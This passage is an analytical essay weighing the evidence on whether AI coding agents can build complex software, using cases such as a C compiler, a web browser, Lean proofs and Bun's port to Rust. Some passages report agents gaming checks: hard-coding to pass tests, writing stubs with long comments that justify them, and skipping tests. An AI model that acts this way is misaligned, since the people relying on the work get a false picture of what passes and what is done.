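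In *When Do LLMs Fail at Programming?*, Fabio Akita, an experienced programmer, describes a project that failed despite his help. In May 2025 he tried to use Gemini 2.5 Pro and the coding tool Aider to build a small chat program in Zig, a young programming language whose rules still change. The model wrote outdated Zig, kept looking for a file in the wrong place after he had corrected it, and broke parts that already worked. After he had spent four or five hours and more than $50, the program opened a chat window but never displayed a reply. Akita did not know Zig well enough to finish it himself.

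He concluded from this that if an LLM has been solving your problems, they must be very simple. This is the shifting definition of "trivial" discussed earlier, under which no success could count against the claim.

Akita has since changed his mind. From February to May 2026, he spent more than 500 hours having models write all his code, producing 24 repositories (separate stores of code) and almost half a million lines of code and documentation. In *Wrapping Up My AI Marathon* (2026), he says a programmer can now work this way all the time.

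Akita's most carefully kept project was a newsletter system built with Claude Code. He reported that it went into production after eight days, with 274 commits and 1,323 automated tests (*From Zero to Post-Production in 1 Week*, 2026). Ten days later it had 335 commits and 1,422 tests (*Software Is Never 'Done'*, 2026), and in May it was still sending an issue every week. He still thinks AI programming by itself is "a recipe for disaster".

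He does not appear to have repeated the Zig test, but his later experience supports a weaker version of what he suspected in 2025, that models struggle with languages that are rare in their training data. Work in Crystal, another less common language, was very rough, while work with the popular web framework Ruby on Rails went more smoothly.

The 2025 failures also predate the November 2025 release of Opus 4.5, which *November Inflection* (2026) treats as a turning point for AI-assisted programming. They are good evidence about the models of their time but not about those of late 2026. But failures continued after its release. In January 2026 the programmer terabytest, in *Do you have any evidence that agentic coding works?*, described asking Codex for an iPhone app that reminds people to feed their pets. After working out a design and a written specification with Codex, terabytest got a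 first version that was surprisingly good but had bugs. Fixing them kept creating others, and terabytest gave up after a weekend.

### What a report can prove

One sound report can refute the claim that no model can do something. Brewster's report comes closest to refuting the claim that LLMs write only trivial code, because the Direct2D replacement is large, its parts depend on one another, and other people can run it. The 50,000 lines at iximiuz Labs are weaker evidence, because many of them came from short tasks into which the founder had already divided the work. Neither case tests the claim that an engineer must stay in charge, since an engineer was in charge of both.

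Developers' reports cannot establish a success rate, however many there are, because nobody knows how many attempts went unreported. Suppose 1,000 developers try similar projects and 200 succeed. If one in ten of the successful developers and one in a hundred of the others write about their projects, readers will find 20 successes and eight failures, and the success rate will look like 71% instead of 20%. If the reporting rates are reversed, perhaps because failures make better stories, readers will find two successes and 80 failures, and the success rate will look like 2%.

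Both kinds of selection happen. Sweigart's list contains only failures, although he says that some of his other experiments worked. People who publish a failure can expect an argument about their methods. Hackaday's *Revisiting Using AI Coding Assistants* (2026) goes through the replies to its writer's earlier unfavourable account. People who replied blamed the tool (Copilot), the model (Claude Haiku 4.5) and the prompts. These objections can be fair, and they apply equally to a reported success that leaves out the same details.

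A few developers do count everything they made. In *$2,800, 21 repos, 24 stars*, evestel reports producing 21 repositories and three deployed platforms in a year. Akita gave 18 of his projects a score out of ten for stability and usability. Five got seven or eight, four got five, and nine got four or less. Even these scores don't measure how often the models succeeded, because several of the low ones went to projects that Akita had lost interest in. The four lowest-scoring projects include one he had never run.

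A report of steered development also cannot show what the agent would have done alone. The developer may have prevented a disaster or supervised more than necessary. Manrubia concluded that he had done too much himself, because the agent could have caught many of the visual bugs if he had asked it to compare screen recordings. The iximiuz account is unusual because it includes something like a comparison. The agent worked on the author dashboard alone twice, each time from one detailed prompt, and failed. It succeeded when the founder took it through the issues one by one. This is good evidence that Opus 4.5 needed steering on that feature, but it covers only one feature and one model.

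Developers also cannot know how long their work would have taken without AI. Hoyt guessed three times as long. Controlled trials are a better way to measure how AI affects developer speed.

### Interests, line counts and closed code

Some authors have a stake in the answer. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said in December 2025 that it had written every line he contributed in the previous 30 days (quoted in Willison, 2025). OpenAI's *harness engineering* describes a product of about a million lines, all written by the company's own agent. Its engineers estimate that this took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand. Small payments may also influence what people report. In the discussion under terabytest's question, one commenter reported an offer of $200 to post about a coding tool.

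An interest can affect which projects people write about and what they leave out, even if what they report is true. Another commenter in that discussion recalled a post by a principal engineer at Google, who had said that Claude Code did in an hour what a team could not do in a year. Two days later, it emerged that the team had built several versions during that year, and that the agent had started from what they had learned and produced a toy version. Accounts by people who had publicly held the opposite view, such as Akita and Hoyt, deserve somewhat more trust in this respect.

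Many of the most striking reports rely on line counts. Willison (2026) partly defends this measure in *Conceptual integrity and counting lines of code*. He says an engineer working by hand usually finishes 50 or 60 lines of production code a day, so a thousand would be a real improvement if the code were as well tested and as easy to maintain. Published reports rarely show that the code meets those conditions, and they do not all count the same thing.

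| Project | Lines reported | Period | What the count leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| iximiuz | About 50,000 more than before | A month | How much is duplicated; the founder complained of copied code |
| Cherny, quoted by Willison | 40,000 added, 38,000 removed | 30 days | How much was new; the code grew by only 2,000 lines |
| OpenAI | About a million | "Weeks" | How much is tests, documentation and configuration |
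| Akita | Almost half a million | February to May | How much is documentation |
| Brewster, quoted by Willison | 180,000 | About three weeks | How good it is, since nobody has reviewed most of it |

The iximiuz figures show that line counts can overstate how much time an agent saves. Fifty thousand lines in a month is about 2,300 per working day, some 40 times Willison's figure for work by hand. But the founder's time estimates for the author profiles and the storage code imply that the agent sped up that work only about two and a half to five times. Much of the remaining time went into deciding what to ask for and checking the results.

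Outsiders can rarely inspect the code. In *36 Hours with Fable* (June 2026), tossrock pointed out that many people who had tried Fable had probably used it on company code they could not share. By contrast, tossrock published the full transcript and code of a complex project. Basecamp and Paint.NET are both closed source, so readers can try the programs but cannot judge how easy the new code will be to change.

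The number of prompts can partly replace a transcript. In *How I rebuilt a game from my childhood using Claude*, tgvashworth reports using about 98 prompts and 77 sub-agents (helpers that the main agent starts) for a browser game with its own programming language. But even a short prompt can settle a major decision, as when the instruction to use a composable determined the design of the page at iximiuz Labs.

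### What a report needs to include

A report of a complex program bears on how much an agent can do by itself only if it gives these facts:

- the date, the exact model and the harness
- what code, tests, documents and programs to imitate existed at the start
- every instruction a person gave after that, ideally as a full transcript
- which faults a person found and which the agent found by itself
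- how much of the code and tests a person wrote or read
- whether anyone uses the program, and what has gone wrong since
- how many other attempts the author made, including restarts and abandoned projects

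## Programs built from nothing by agents left to work alone

In early 2026, engineers at two companies gave groups of agents a large goal and left them to work for a week or more. The goal was a compiler for the programming language C at Anthropic and a web browser at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor.

### A C compiler by 16 agents

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler in two weeks. Carlini wanted it to be able to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, which is written mostly in C. The agents wrote the compiler in the language Rust, had no internet access and could use only Rust's standard library. Over nearly 2,000 sessions they read 2 billion tokens and produced 140 million, at a cost of just under $20,000.

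The finished compiler is a substantial program, with about 100,000 lines of code and parts that depend on one another. It can build a working copy of Linux 6.9 for x86, ARM and RISC-V processors, although the x86 version needs some outside help. It can also build the databases SQLite, PostgreSQL and Redis, the video tool FFmpeg and the game Doom, and it passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

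The agents produced about 1,400 tokens for each line of code they kept. A line usually takes perhaps ten tokens, so most of their output must have been reasoning, commands, and code they later replaced.

Claude Code normally solves part of a long problem and then waits for a person. Carlini put it in a loop that started a new session whenever the last one ended. Each session began with the same prompt, which told the agent to split the problem into small pieces, keep track of its work, choose the next piece and continue until the compiler was perfect. No context carried over between sessions, so the agents also had instructions to keep detailed progress files for later sessions.

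An agent claimed a task by putting a small text file named after the task in a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git, the system that stored the shared code, accepted only the first claim, and the second agent had to choose another task. After finishing, the agent merged the others' changes with its own, uploaded the result and deleted the text file. No agent managed the others, but Carlini gave some agents standing jobs, such as removing duplicate code, writing documentation or criticising the design as an experienced Rust programmer would.

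He also had to design the tests around the agents' weaknesses. Long test logs would have filled their context windows, so the tests printed a few lines and saved the rest to a file. The agents had no sense of time and would run tests for hours, so he added a fast option that ran a random 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent had its own sample, which stayed the same from run to run so that the agent could tell when it had broken something. Sixteen independent 10% samples would together cover about 81% of the tests.

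### GCC as an oracle

While hundreds of separate tests were failing, the agents could easily divide the work by each taking a different one. But the Linux kernel was one enormous test, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes.

Carlini solved this with GCC, a C compiler that programmers have trusted for decades. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in the files Claude's compiler had handled. If it failed, the test program could switch some of those files to GCC and try again.

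If Claude's compiler mistranslates one of 1,024 files, switching half of them to GCC shows which half contains the bad file, and ten rounds of halving find it. This method let different agents work on different bugs in different files. Some faults appeared only when Claude's compiler handled two particular files together, and these required a further search for failing pairs.

The agents could therefore use GCC to locate errors as well as detect them. Few new programs can be checked this well, because doing so requires a finished program that does the same job and can swap parts with the new one.

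### What the compiler lacked

Carlini lists several shortcomings:

- On x86 processors, Linux starts in an old 16-bit mode, and its code for that stage must fit in 32 kilobytes. Claude's compiler produced more than 60, so it hands this stage to GCC. The ARM and RISC-V versions don't need this.
- The agents' assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into machine code and join the pieces, were unfinished and buggy. The demonstration used GCC's.
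- The compiler fails on some projects and can't yet replace an ordinary one.
- The programs it produces are less efficient than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations turned off.
- The Rust code is reasonable but far below the standard of an expert.

He tried hard to fix several of these and mostly failed, because new features and repairs kept breaking things that had worked. This is the kind of trouble you would expect from Conrad Irwin's argument about mental models. With Opus 4.6 and this harness, the problem became serious at around 100,000 lines.

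Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM and the C compiler Clang, examined the code and its history. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) calls the compiler a competent textbook implementation, the kind a strong undergraduate team might build early in a project. The first major set of changes laid out a conventional architecture, and the agents kept to it across all the main parts. He saw nothing new in the design, and many of the internal concepts come straight from LLVM.

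Lattner's main criticism was that the agents often aimed to pass tests when a person would have looked for a general solution. *Claude's C Compiler shows AI elevates the role of human judgment*, a one-line summary of his review, mentions hard-coding to pass tests. He expected the compiler to do poorly on programs unlike its tests, and its list of reported bugs seemed to confirm this.

The review is evidence against the idea that LLMs can write functions but can't keep a large design coherent, at least when textbooks describe that design. It also supports the reliability claim, since passing 99% of a test suite is little evidence that the compiler works on other programs if the agents shaped it around that suite.

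Steve Sinofsky disputed some admirers' claim that Claude had done in two weeks what took people 37 years. InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* quotes him as saying that GCC already worked fully for the C of 1987. Its developers spent the later decades on new platforms, optimisations and changes to the language.

### How much of the work a person did

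Carlini says most of his effort went into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. The work divided roughly as follows.

| Part of the work | Person | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A C compiler with no outside libraries that can build Linux | Choice of the next task |
| Specification | Compatibility with GCC, support for several processors, a few design requirements | The rest of the design |
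| Tests | Existing test suites, scripts for building open-source programs, new tests for mistakes he noticed | Running the tests and interpreting the results |
| Corrections | Changes to the tests and the harness | Changes to the compiler |
| Decision to ship | Publication as an experiment | None |

One design requirement was an internal form of the program in which each variable receives a value only once, which makes optimisation easier. He gave no details of how to build it.

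The individual sessions were unattended, but the two-week project falls between delegated tasks and an unattended run because Carlini intervened along the way. When the agents got stuck on the kernel, he devised the comparison with GCC. Late in the work, they began to break old features whenever they added new ones, so he added a system that checked each change more strictly. A critic quoted by InfoQ emphasized these interventions.

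The compiler did need an engineer, which supports the human-in-charge claim to some extent. He noticed what kind of mistake the agents were making and built something that would expose it, but he didn't go through their changes one by one or tell them how to fix a bug. The founder of iximiuz Labs had to do much more for a single dashboard, although the compiler is far larger. One difference is that the dashboard had no reference program to compare it with, as the compiler had in GCC.

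### Cursor's web browser

A browser is harder to check than a compiler because a page can be slightly wrong in many ways. Cursor announced its browser, FastRender, in January 2026, a few weeks before the compiler appeared. Wilson Lin, the engineer responsible, reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that agents worked on it for close to a week and wrote over a million lines. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, put the figure at three million, according to a summary of The Register's *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale*. The two counts probably cover different files or dates.

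Cursor's first method of dividing the work also used locks. All the agents recorded their tasks in one shared file, which an agent had to lock before changing. Some held the lock too long or failed to release it, and 20 agents worked at the pace of two or three. The compiler's agents avoided this delay because each of their locks covered a single task.

With the lock gone and nobody in charge, the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. Carlini doesn't report this trouble, perhaps because failing tests kept giving his agents specific problems to solve.

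Lin then separated the roles. Planners explored the code and created tasks, and could start more planners for specific areas. Each worker completed one task without interacting with other workers. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decided whether to continue.

In the interview *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), Lin said that about 2,000 agents were running at the peak, making thousands of commits an hour. He could stop a run but not steer it, so the week-long browser run was more strictly unattended than the compiler project. He could, however, revise the harness and instructions between runs during the three weeks of research. Beforehand, he gave the agents the published web standards and reference images to compare with screenshots of their own pages.

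#### Failing builds

Two days after Cursor announced the browser, a programmer tried to build it and got 34 errors. *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) also reports that a search through the last 100 commits found none that compiled cleanly. The announcement gave no build instructions and didn't point to a working version.

Lin, posting as wilsonzlin, replied that some build errors he knew of were now fixed. There were instructions by 19 January, and Willison (2026) reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that he followed them and got a working browser window. Google's home page looked mostly right, apart from some badly styled buttons and a huge plus sign near one of them. His own blog was legible, with a few misplaced quotation marks. JavaScript, the language that makes pages interactive, was off because an agent had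 disabled the unfinished part.

It isn't clear who repaired the build. Other programmers discussing Lin's reply asked whether an agent had done it alone. In the project's history, they found signs of Cursor's agent, a contribution from Google's agent Jules and several user names. People may therefore have helped produce the working version after the agents' run.

Lin's interview suggests why so many versions failed to compile. If every change had to leave the whole program working, agents would often have to wait for one another. The harness therefore let small errors in, and other agents usually fixed them a few commits later. With thousands of commits an hour, there could always be an error somewhere even if none lasted long. If so, 100 broken versions in a row don't prove that the browser never worked, but someone has to stop the agents and fix the remaining errors before anyone can use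 the result.

#### Borrowed libraries and design

Truell had described the browser's rendering engine, which turns a page's code into a picture, as "from-scratch". Another commenter, nindalf, found that the project read HTML and CSS, the languages that define a page's content and appearance, with existing libraries from Servo, a browser engine that Mozilla started. nindalf also found that it used a third existing library to run JavaScript, and concluded that the agents had merely wrapped Servo.

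Lin conceded that the agents shouldn't have borrowed some core components and said he had begun to remove them. But he denied that the agents had only connected other people's code, since they were also building the page model, the drawing system and much of the text handling. The project's own JavaScript engine had started from a copy of a parser he had written earlier.

Lin told Willison that the agents had chosen nearly all the libraries and that he had never specified what they had to write themselves. One agent had added a ready-made JavaScript engine so that it wouldn't have to wait for the agents that were building one. This was a sensible way to finish a browser, but it weakened the project as a demonstration that agents can write one from nothing, and Lin hadn't specified in his instructions which of these he wanted.

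Gregory Terzian, a browser engineer who posts as polyglotfacto, thought the agents' own work was the bigger problem. He accepted that they hadn't simply copied an existing engine, but called the result "a uniquely bad design". His example was the loop that redraws the page. The HTML standard treats redrawing as a normal task and requires the browser to run certain small pending jobs after every task. The agents' design document didn't treat redrawing as a normal task. The agents had a copy of the standard but seem to have misread it.

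Terzian concluded that unsupervised AI can't write a browser or any other complex software. The browser is good evidence that GPT-5.2, in that harness, needed someone to check the program's architecture, but it can't support the wider conclusion. Claude's compiler, which appeared within weeks, is evidence against that conclusion because Lattner found its architecture sound, though unoriginal.

Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) rated the browser's code 1.3 out of five for maintainability, among the worst 5% of systems the firm sees. The firm estimates that a change would take about four times as long as in a well-built program. It sells tools for improving code quality, so it has an interest in such findings, but it applied the same model it uses for other companies' software. It also calculated that people would need 110 years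 of labour to write as much code, though needless code raises that figure because it is based on the browser's size. Oliver Medhurst, a former Mozilla engineer quoted by The Register, said that the browsers Servo and Ladybird do much more with about a million lines each.

Nobody at Cursor presented the browser as a finished product. Jonas Nelle, one of its engineers, said he "wouldn't download it and delete Chrome today" (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*). According to Lin, the purpose was to study how to coordinate agents, and the browser was just a convenient test. Software Improvement Group cites an estimate that building the browser used 10 to 20 trillion tokens, which would have cost several million dollars at list prices.

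### A smaller browser by one developer

The critic who had failed to build Cursor's browser, embedding-shape, then tried to make a better one with a single agent, Codex running GPT-5.2. The rules in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* were three days of work, no outside Rust libraries, and support for Windows, macOS and Linux.

The browser had about 20,000 lines of code, of which about 6,000 only added support for Windows and macOS. In *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, Willison (2026) reports installing it and being impressed.

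| | Cursor's browser | The one-developer browser |
|---|---|---|
| Person's role | No steering during a run | Steering over three days |
| Agents | About 2,000 at the peak | One |
| Time | About a week, within a three-week project | Three days |
| Lines | One to three million | About 20,000 |
| Outside code | Several libraries, including parts of Servo | No Rust libraries; the operating system draws text and images |
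| Function | Several well-known sites usable or legible, with glitches; JavaScript unfinished | Renders pages written in HTML and CSS |

Cursor's agents wrote at least 50 times as much code as the other project. They were attempting more, including a JavaScript engine, but the extra code made little visible difference when displaying a simple page. Both projects used GPT-5.2, so the model alone doesn't explain the bloat.

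Some of the difference probably comes from the developer's decisions about what to leave out, and some from having 2,000 agents add code at once. Separating these causes would take a third project, in which one agent worked for three days on the same requirements without steering. The small browser belongs with the developers' reports in the previous section, as another case in which a person's direction made the result much simpler.

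### Proofs of many millions of lines

Some far larger bodies of code that agents wrote in the second half of 2026 are mathematical proofs. They are in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument, so the agents have a nearly perfect way to tell whether their work is correct.

In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic reports that they followed an existing proof, writing 13 million lines and proving 29,500 intermediate theorems in 11 days. The only mathematical help came from the researcher Tianyi Peng, who occasionally told them which theorem to work on first.

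The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng built with colleagues, including others at DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University laboratory. Prove2Me recorded which theorems depended on which, and the agents used this record to choose what to prove next. This bears directly on Irwin's argument, because the agents couldn't keep an accurate picture of the project by themselves but no longer had to once a program kept one for them.

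Lean also kept errors from accumulating, because it rejects every faulty proof and the agents could try again until each one was correct. Without checks, agents that got each theorem right 99% of the time would have had less than a one in 10^128 chance of getting all 29,500 right.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, from November 2026, is larger still, at about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, guided Claude for months, so the work wasn't unattended (Torres, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, 2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof a day after its release, using several independent checking programs (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). This precaution had become more important because AI models had been finding bugs in Lean's own checker (Breitner, *Riemann con leche*, 2026).

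Within a week, Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic had used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 of its original length. According to Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, volunteers who only deleted unused code had removed about 8%.

The two proofs differ from software with users because a proof has one fixed requirement and doesn't need to be fast, secure or pleasant to use. They are strong evidence that agents can produce huge, interdependent bodies of correct code when they have a complete check for it, but weak evidence about programs for which nobody has such a check.

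### Familiar programs and ready-made tests

The projects turned out better where the checks were better. Lean catches every faulty step, and the proofs are correct. The compiler could be checked against large test suites and GCC, and it works on most of what its author tried. The browser's agents had standards to read and screenshots to compare, and the browser partly worked. But the models and harnesses also differed, so three kinds of project aren't enough to show how much of the difference in results is due to the checks.

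Compilers may also suit LLMs especially well. Lattner notes that they have regular structures, consistent names and clear criteria for success, and that Claude's training data included LLVM and GCC. In his view, Claude "effectively translated large swaths of them into Rust". Cutting off the internet doesn't stop a model from using what it learned in training, and memorised code is also a problem for the benchmarks below. Lattner doesn't fault the agents for this, since he learned from GCC himself when he built Clang. But it makes the compiler poor evidence of how well agents can write unfamiliar kinds of programs.

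Familiarity can't be the whole explanation. Carlini had set the same task for earlier Claude 4 models, which presumably learned from much the same public compilers. The early Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any real large project. Evidently a model needed to be able to carry a long project through as well as know how compilers work. Part of the progress may also have come from improvements to his harness over the same period.

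The small browser shows that an agent can do without ready-made tests. Its developer had put web standards and a large public test suite where the agent could find them, but told a commenter, hedgehog, that the agent apparently never looked at them. It seems to have relied on what it knew about web pages and on a person who could see whether the pages looked right. An agent working alone would have needed another way to check the pages.

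An existing program can show agents what new code has to do, as it did in two of Cursor's projects. In one, agents spent over three weeks moving the company's own editor from one user-interface framework, Solid, to another, React, adding 266,000 lines and deleting 193,000. When Lin wrote, the new code was passing the automated checks but still needed careful review. In the other, smaller project, an agent made a video renderer 25 times faster, and Cursor accepted the code for an upcoming product.

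A payroll system for a company with its own rules would be a harder test than any of these. No textbook or public test suite covers those rules, and there may be no older program that follows them correctly. Someone would have to find out the rules and write them in a form the agents could check their work against. If agents did this themselves and the system then paid people correctly, it would be much stronger evidence against the human-in-charge claim than another compiler would be.

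## The port of Bun, a production system, from Zig to Rust

In May 2026, agents ported Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust, which means they rewrote it in Rust and kept its behaviour the same. Unlike the C compiler and the browser, which were experiments, the new version of Bun went to millions of users.

Bun runs JavaScript and TypeScript programs outside a web browser, as its older competitor Node.js does. It also installs packages, runs tests and combines source files for release. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote the first version in a year without LLMs. His *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) is the main account of the port. He says Bun has over 22 million monthly downloads.

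Sumner has an interest in the result. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an unreleased version of its model Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's Claude Code also runs on Bun. However, Bun is open source, so outsiders can inspect the new code, which they can't do with Basecamp or Paint.NET.

### Why Sumner wanted Rust

A program has to release memory it no longer needs. If it doesn't, memory leaks until the program slows down or crashes. If it releases memory too early and then uses it, or releases it twice, it can crash immediately or open a security hole. JavaScript frees memory automatically with a garbage collector, but in Zig the programmer has to free it. Bun mixes the two approaches, and Sumner was tired of the resulting bugs. One function for encrypted connections leaked about 6.5 kilobytes every time a program called it.

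In Zig, a programmer writes the cleanup instruction at each place that needs one. In Rust, a programmer can attach it to a type of data once, and it runs automatically whenever the program has finished with data of that type. Rust's compiler also rejects code that uses memory after giving it back, except in blocks the programmer has marked as unsafe.

Sumner estimated that a port by hand would take three engineers who knew the code about a year, with no time for other improvements. The team would never have done that. He decided to spend a week finding out whether the new model could do the port, and at first he didn't expect it to work.

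### From a porting guide to passing tests

He chose to port everything at once and to keep the Rust as close to the Zig as possible, leaving improvements in style for later. He had used the same approach by hand in 2021, when he began Bun by porting part of another tool from Go to Zig.

The preparation produced two documents, one of which was a porting guide. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into the guide. Gergely describes it in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* as a 600-line file whose instructions make sense to a Rust expert. One rule banned Rust's standard functions for files and networking, because Bun handles both itself.

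The second document was a table of lifetimes, meaning how long each piece of data has to stay in memory. Rust often requires this information, but Zig code doesn't record it. Agents traced how the program used every field of every data structure and proposed a lifetime for each. Other agents criticised the proposals, and the agents that did the translation then used the table as a guide.

Sumner tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. Two minutes into the full run, the agents began undoing one another's work. One ran a Git command that set aside every unsaved change in their shared folder, and other commands restored or discarded changes. Sumner couldn't give each agent its own copy of the code because the disk would have filled up. He had Claude change the instructions to forbid slow commands and any Git command except one that saved a specific file. He then split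 the agents among four copies of the code, with 16 agents on each.

At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. None of it worked yet, since nobody had tried to compile it. Sumner also wanted to divide the program into about 100 separately compiled parts, called crates, to make it compile faster. Crates can't depend on one another in a circle, but the Zig code had many such circles. Agents worked out where to move code to break these circles, and the compiler then reported about 16,000 errors.

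That number may make the work look harder than it was. When Sumner, posting as Jarred, mentioned the errors in an online discussion, the commenter folderquestion asked how many of them were independent. One wrong lifetime can cause an error in every function that uses the data. Still, according to Gergely, the agents cleared the errors between midnight and 11:30 a.m., while Sumner and his team were sleeping.

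Before that, some agents had replaced functions that wouldn't compile with stubs, which have the right name but do none of the work, and had written long comments to justify this. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. The agents stopped writing stubs within a few hours.

The agents next got Bun to print its version number, then to run each of its commands, and finally to run its tests. Some of these tests start 10,000 processes or write gigabytes to disk, and the machine crashed several times. When the project's build servers first ran the whole suite, 972 test files failed. Two days later, 23 failed, and after another day and a half, every test passed on Linux. Sumner checked that the agents hadn't skipped any tests, which Claude Code had done at iximiuz Labs. On 14 May, 11 days after starting, he merged the port into Bun's main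 code.

He watched the agents' output for most of those days. When something went wrong, he usually changed the instructions that had produced the mistake and let the agents redo the work, much as Carlini did with the compiler.

### Separate agents for writing and reviewing

The agents worked in groups of four. One wrote the code, two reviewed it, and the fourth applied the reviewers' corrections. While the agents were fixing compiler errors, 16 groups ran at once, so 16 of the 64 agents were proposing changes and 32 were reviewing them.

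The reviewers worked in separate context windows. They saw the change but none of the writer's reasoning, and they had instructions to assume that the code was wrong. Sumner thinks a model that has just written something leans towards accepting it, as a human programmer does. A model that reviews its code in the same conversation also has all its earlier arguments for that code in its context.

One of the bugs they caught involved a pipe, a channel that carries data between two programs. Bun had finished with the pipe and passed it to libuv, a C library, to close. libuv keeps the pipe's memory address for a moment before calling a function in Bun that frees the memory. But the agent had put the pipe in a Box, a Rust container that frees its memory automatically at the end of a block of code. libuv would have been left with an invalid address, and Bun would have freed the same memory twice.

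The code compiled because Rust can't check what a C library does with an address. The reviewer's correction stopped the Box from cleaning up, so that only the later function did. Automatic cleanup was the main reason for moving to Rust, but here it introduced the kind of bug that Sumner wanted to get rid of.

Reviewing a port is easier than reviewing new code because a reviewer can compare each piece of Rust with the Zig it came from, instead of judging whether it meets a requirement written in English. But both reviewers were the same model as the writer, and two such reviews missed most of the planted errors in Song's study. Sumner gives several examples of errors his reviewers caught but doesn't say what share of errors they caught. The compiler and the tests mattered because they could catch mistakes that all the copies of Claude shared.

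### The scale and the cost

Sumner's figures for the port are:

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Original Zig code | 535,496 lines, not counting comments |
| Lines added by the port | 1,009,272 |
| Agents at the peak | About 64 |
| Time until all tests passed | 11 days |
| Tokens read | 5.9 billion new, 72 billion cached |
| Tokens written | 690 million |
| Cost at Anthropic's public prices | About $165,000 |
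| Checks made by the test suite | 1.39 million on Linux, 1.26 million on macOS, 1.01 million on Windows |
| Known regressions | 19, all fixed by July |
| Old bugs fixed in the new version | 128 by July |

The cached tokens are text that the model had processed in an earlier request and that was sent again. The agents wrote about 680 tokens for each line the port added, roughly half as many per line as the agents that built the C compiler.

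Willison (2026) points out in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that Anthropic's staff don't pay for tokens, so Sumner could afford to experiment. Mitchell Hashimoto, co-founder of the software company HashiCorp, nevertheless called $165,000 an incredible deal. Gergely quotes his reasoning that no engineer on that salary could have done the same work.

### A call that vanished

The 19 regressions got past the compiler, the reviewers and the tests. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently in each.

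The clearest example is in Bun's development server, which updates a web page while a programmer edits its code. One line of Zig both added a file to the list of things to reload and asserted that the file was in the expected position. An assertion is a check that programmers add to expose their own mistakes.

Zig's `assert` is an ordinary function, so Bun evaluates its argument before calling it. Here, the argument checks whether the position is right, which requires adding the file. The agents translated the line with Rust's similar-looking `debug_assert!`, but Rust removes everything inside a `debug_assert!` from release builds, the optimised versions that users receive. This removed the call that added the file along with the check.

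Live updating then failed with an error in some projects that used React, a library for building web pages. It kept working in debug builds, which programmers use for testing. A correct translation would add the file first, store its position, and put only the comparison inside `debug_assert!`.

A reviewer comparing the two lines would have seen almost the same words in the same order. To notice the fault, the reviewer had to know how each language treats assertions in a release build and see that this assertion also changed something. Claude has very likely read about how both languages do this, but neither the writer nor the reviewers applied that knowledge here.

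Another regression came from a temporary number that an agent had put in and nobody replaced, despite a comment saying that a later phase would. It limited Bun to storing 270,272 long file names instead of 8.4 million, and real projects needed more. The lower limit also exposed an old mistake in the Zig code that the agents had copied. Rust stopped the program at that point, whereas the Zig version on macOS and Linux would have written past the end of a list.

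### The critics

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, has a stake in the matter because Bun used to give Zig's foundation $60,000 a year and the relationship had soured before the port. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) admits that the port was done even though he hadn't thought the technology was good enough.

Sumner justified merging a million lines that people had mostly not read by pointing to the test suite. Kelley's best argument is that the same suite had missed all the bugs that made Sumner want to leave Zig, so there is little reason to expect it to catch bugs introduced by the port.

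The tests and the compiler catch different faults. The tests are well suited to checking whether the Rust version does what the Zig version did. But many of the old bugs were memory errors that appeared only under unusual timing. Tests often miss these, while Rust's compiler rules out many of them in safe code. By July, about 27,000 of Bun's 780,000 lines of Rust were still in unsafe blocks, mostly single lines that deal with C or C++ code, where problems like the pipe bug can still occur. The 19 regressions show that the test suite didn't cover everything, and Kelley is right that passing it couldn't prove the port free of new faults.

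After the merge, Sumner's team ran 11 rounds of automated security review and began fuzzing Bun's parsers, which means feeding them huge numbers of generated inputs to find ones that make them fail. By the time Sumner wrote about the port, a hundred billion runs had led to about 15 fixes.

Kelley also disputes that Rust deserves credit for the improvements. Bun became 2% to 5% faster, which Sumner attributes to a cross-language optimisation that Zig also supports. Part of the reduction in its size came from work unrelated to the port. Kelley thinks teams get rid of bugs by spending time on them, whatever the language. Tero Piirainen, a disillusioned Bun user, similarly suggests in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* that the team could have put the same AI-assisted effort into disciplined Zig.

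Nobody tried that, so nobody knows how much of the gain came from Rust. This matters to someone choosing a programming language, but much less to whether agents can write complex software. For that question, it would be enough if the new version worked as well as the old one.

Sumner says the team had fuzzed Bun around the clock before the port, but Kelley says team members told him they weren't fuzzing anything. This contradiction is a reason to give more weight to the parts of Sumner's account that outsiders can check.

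### The port in use

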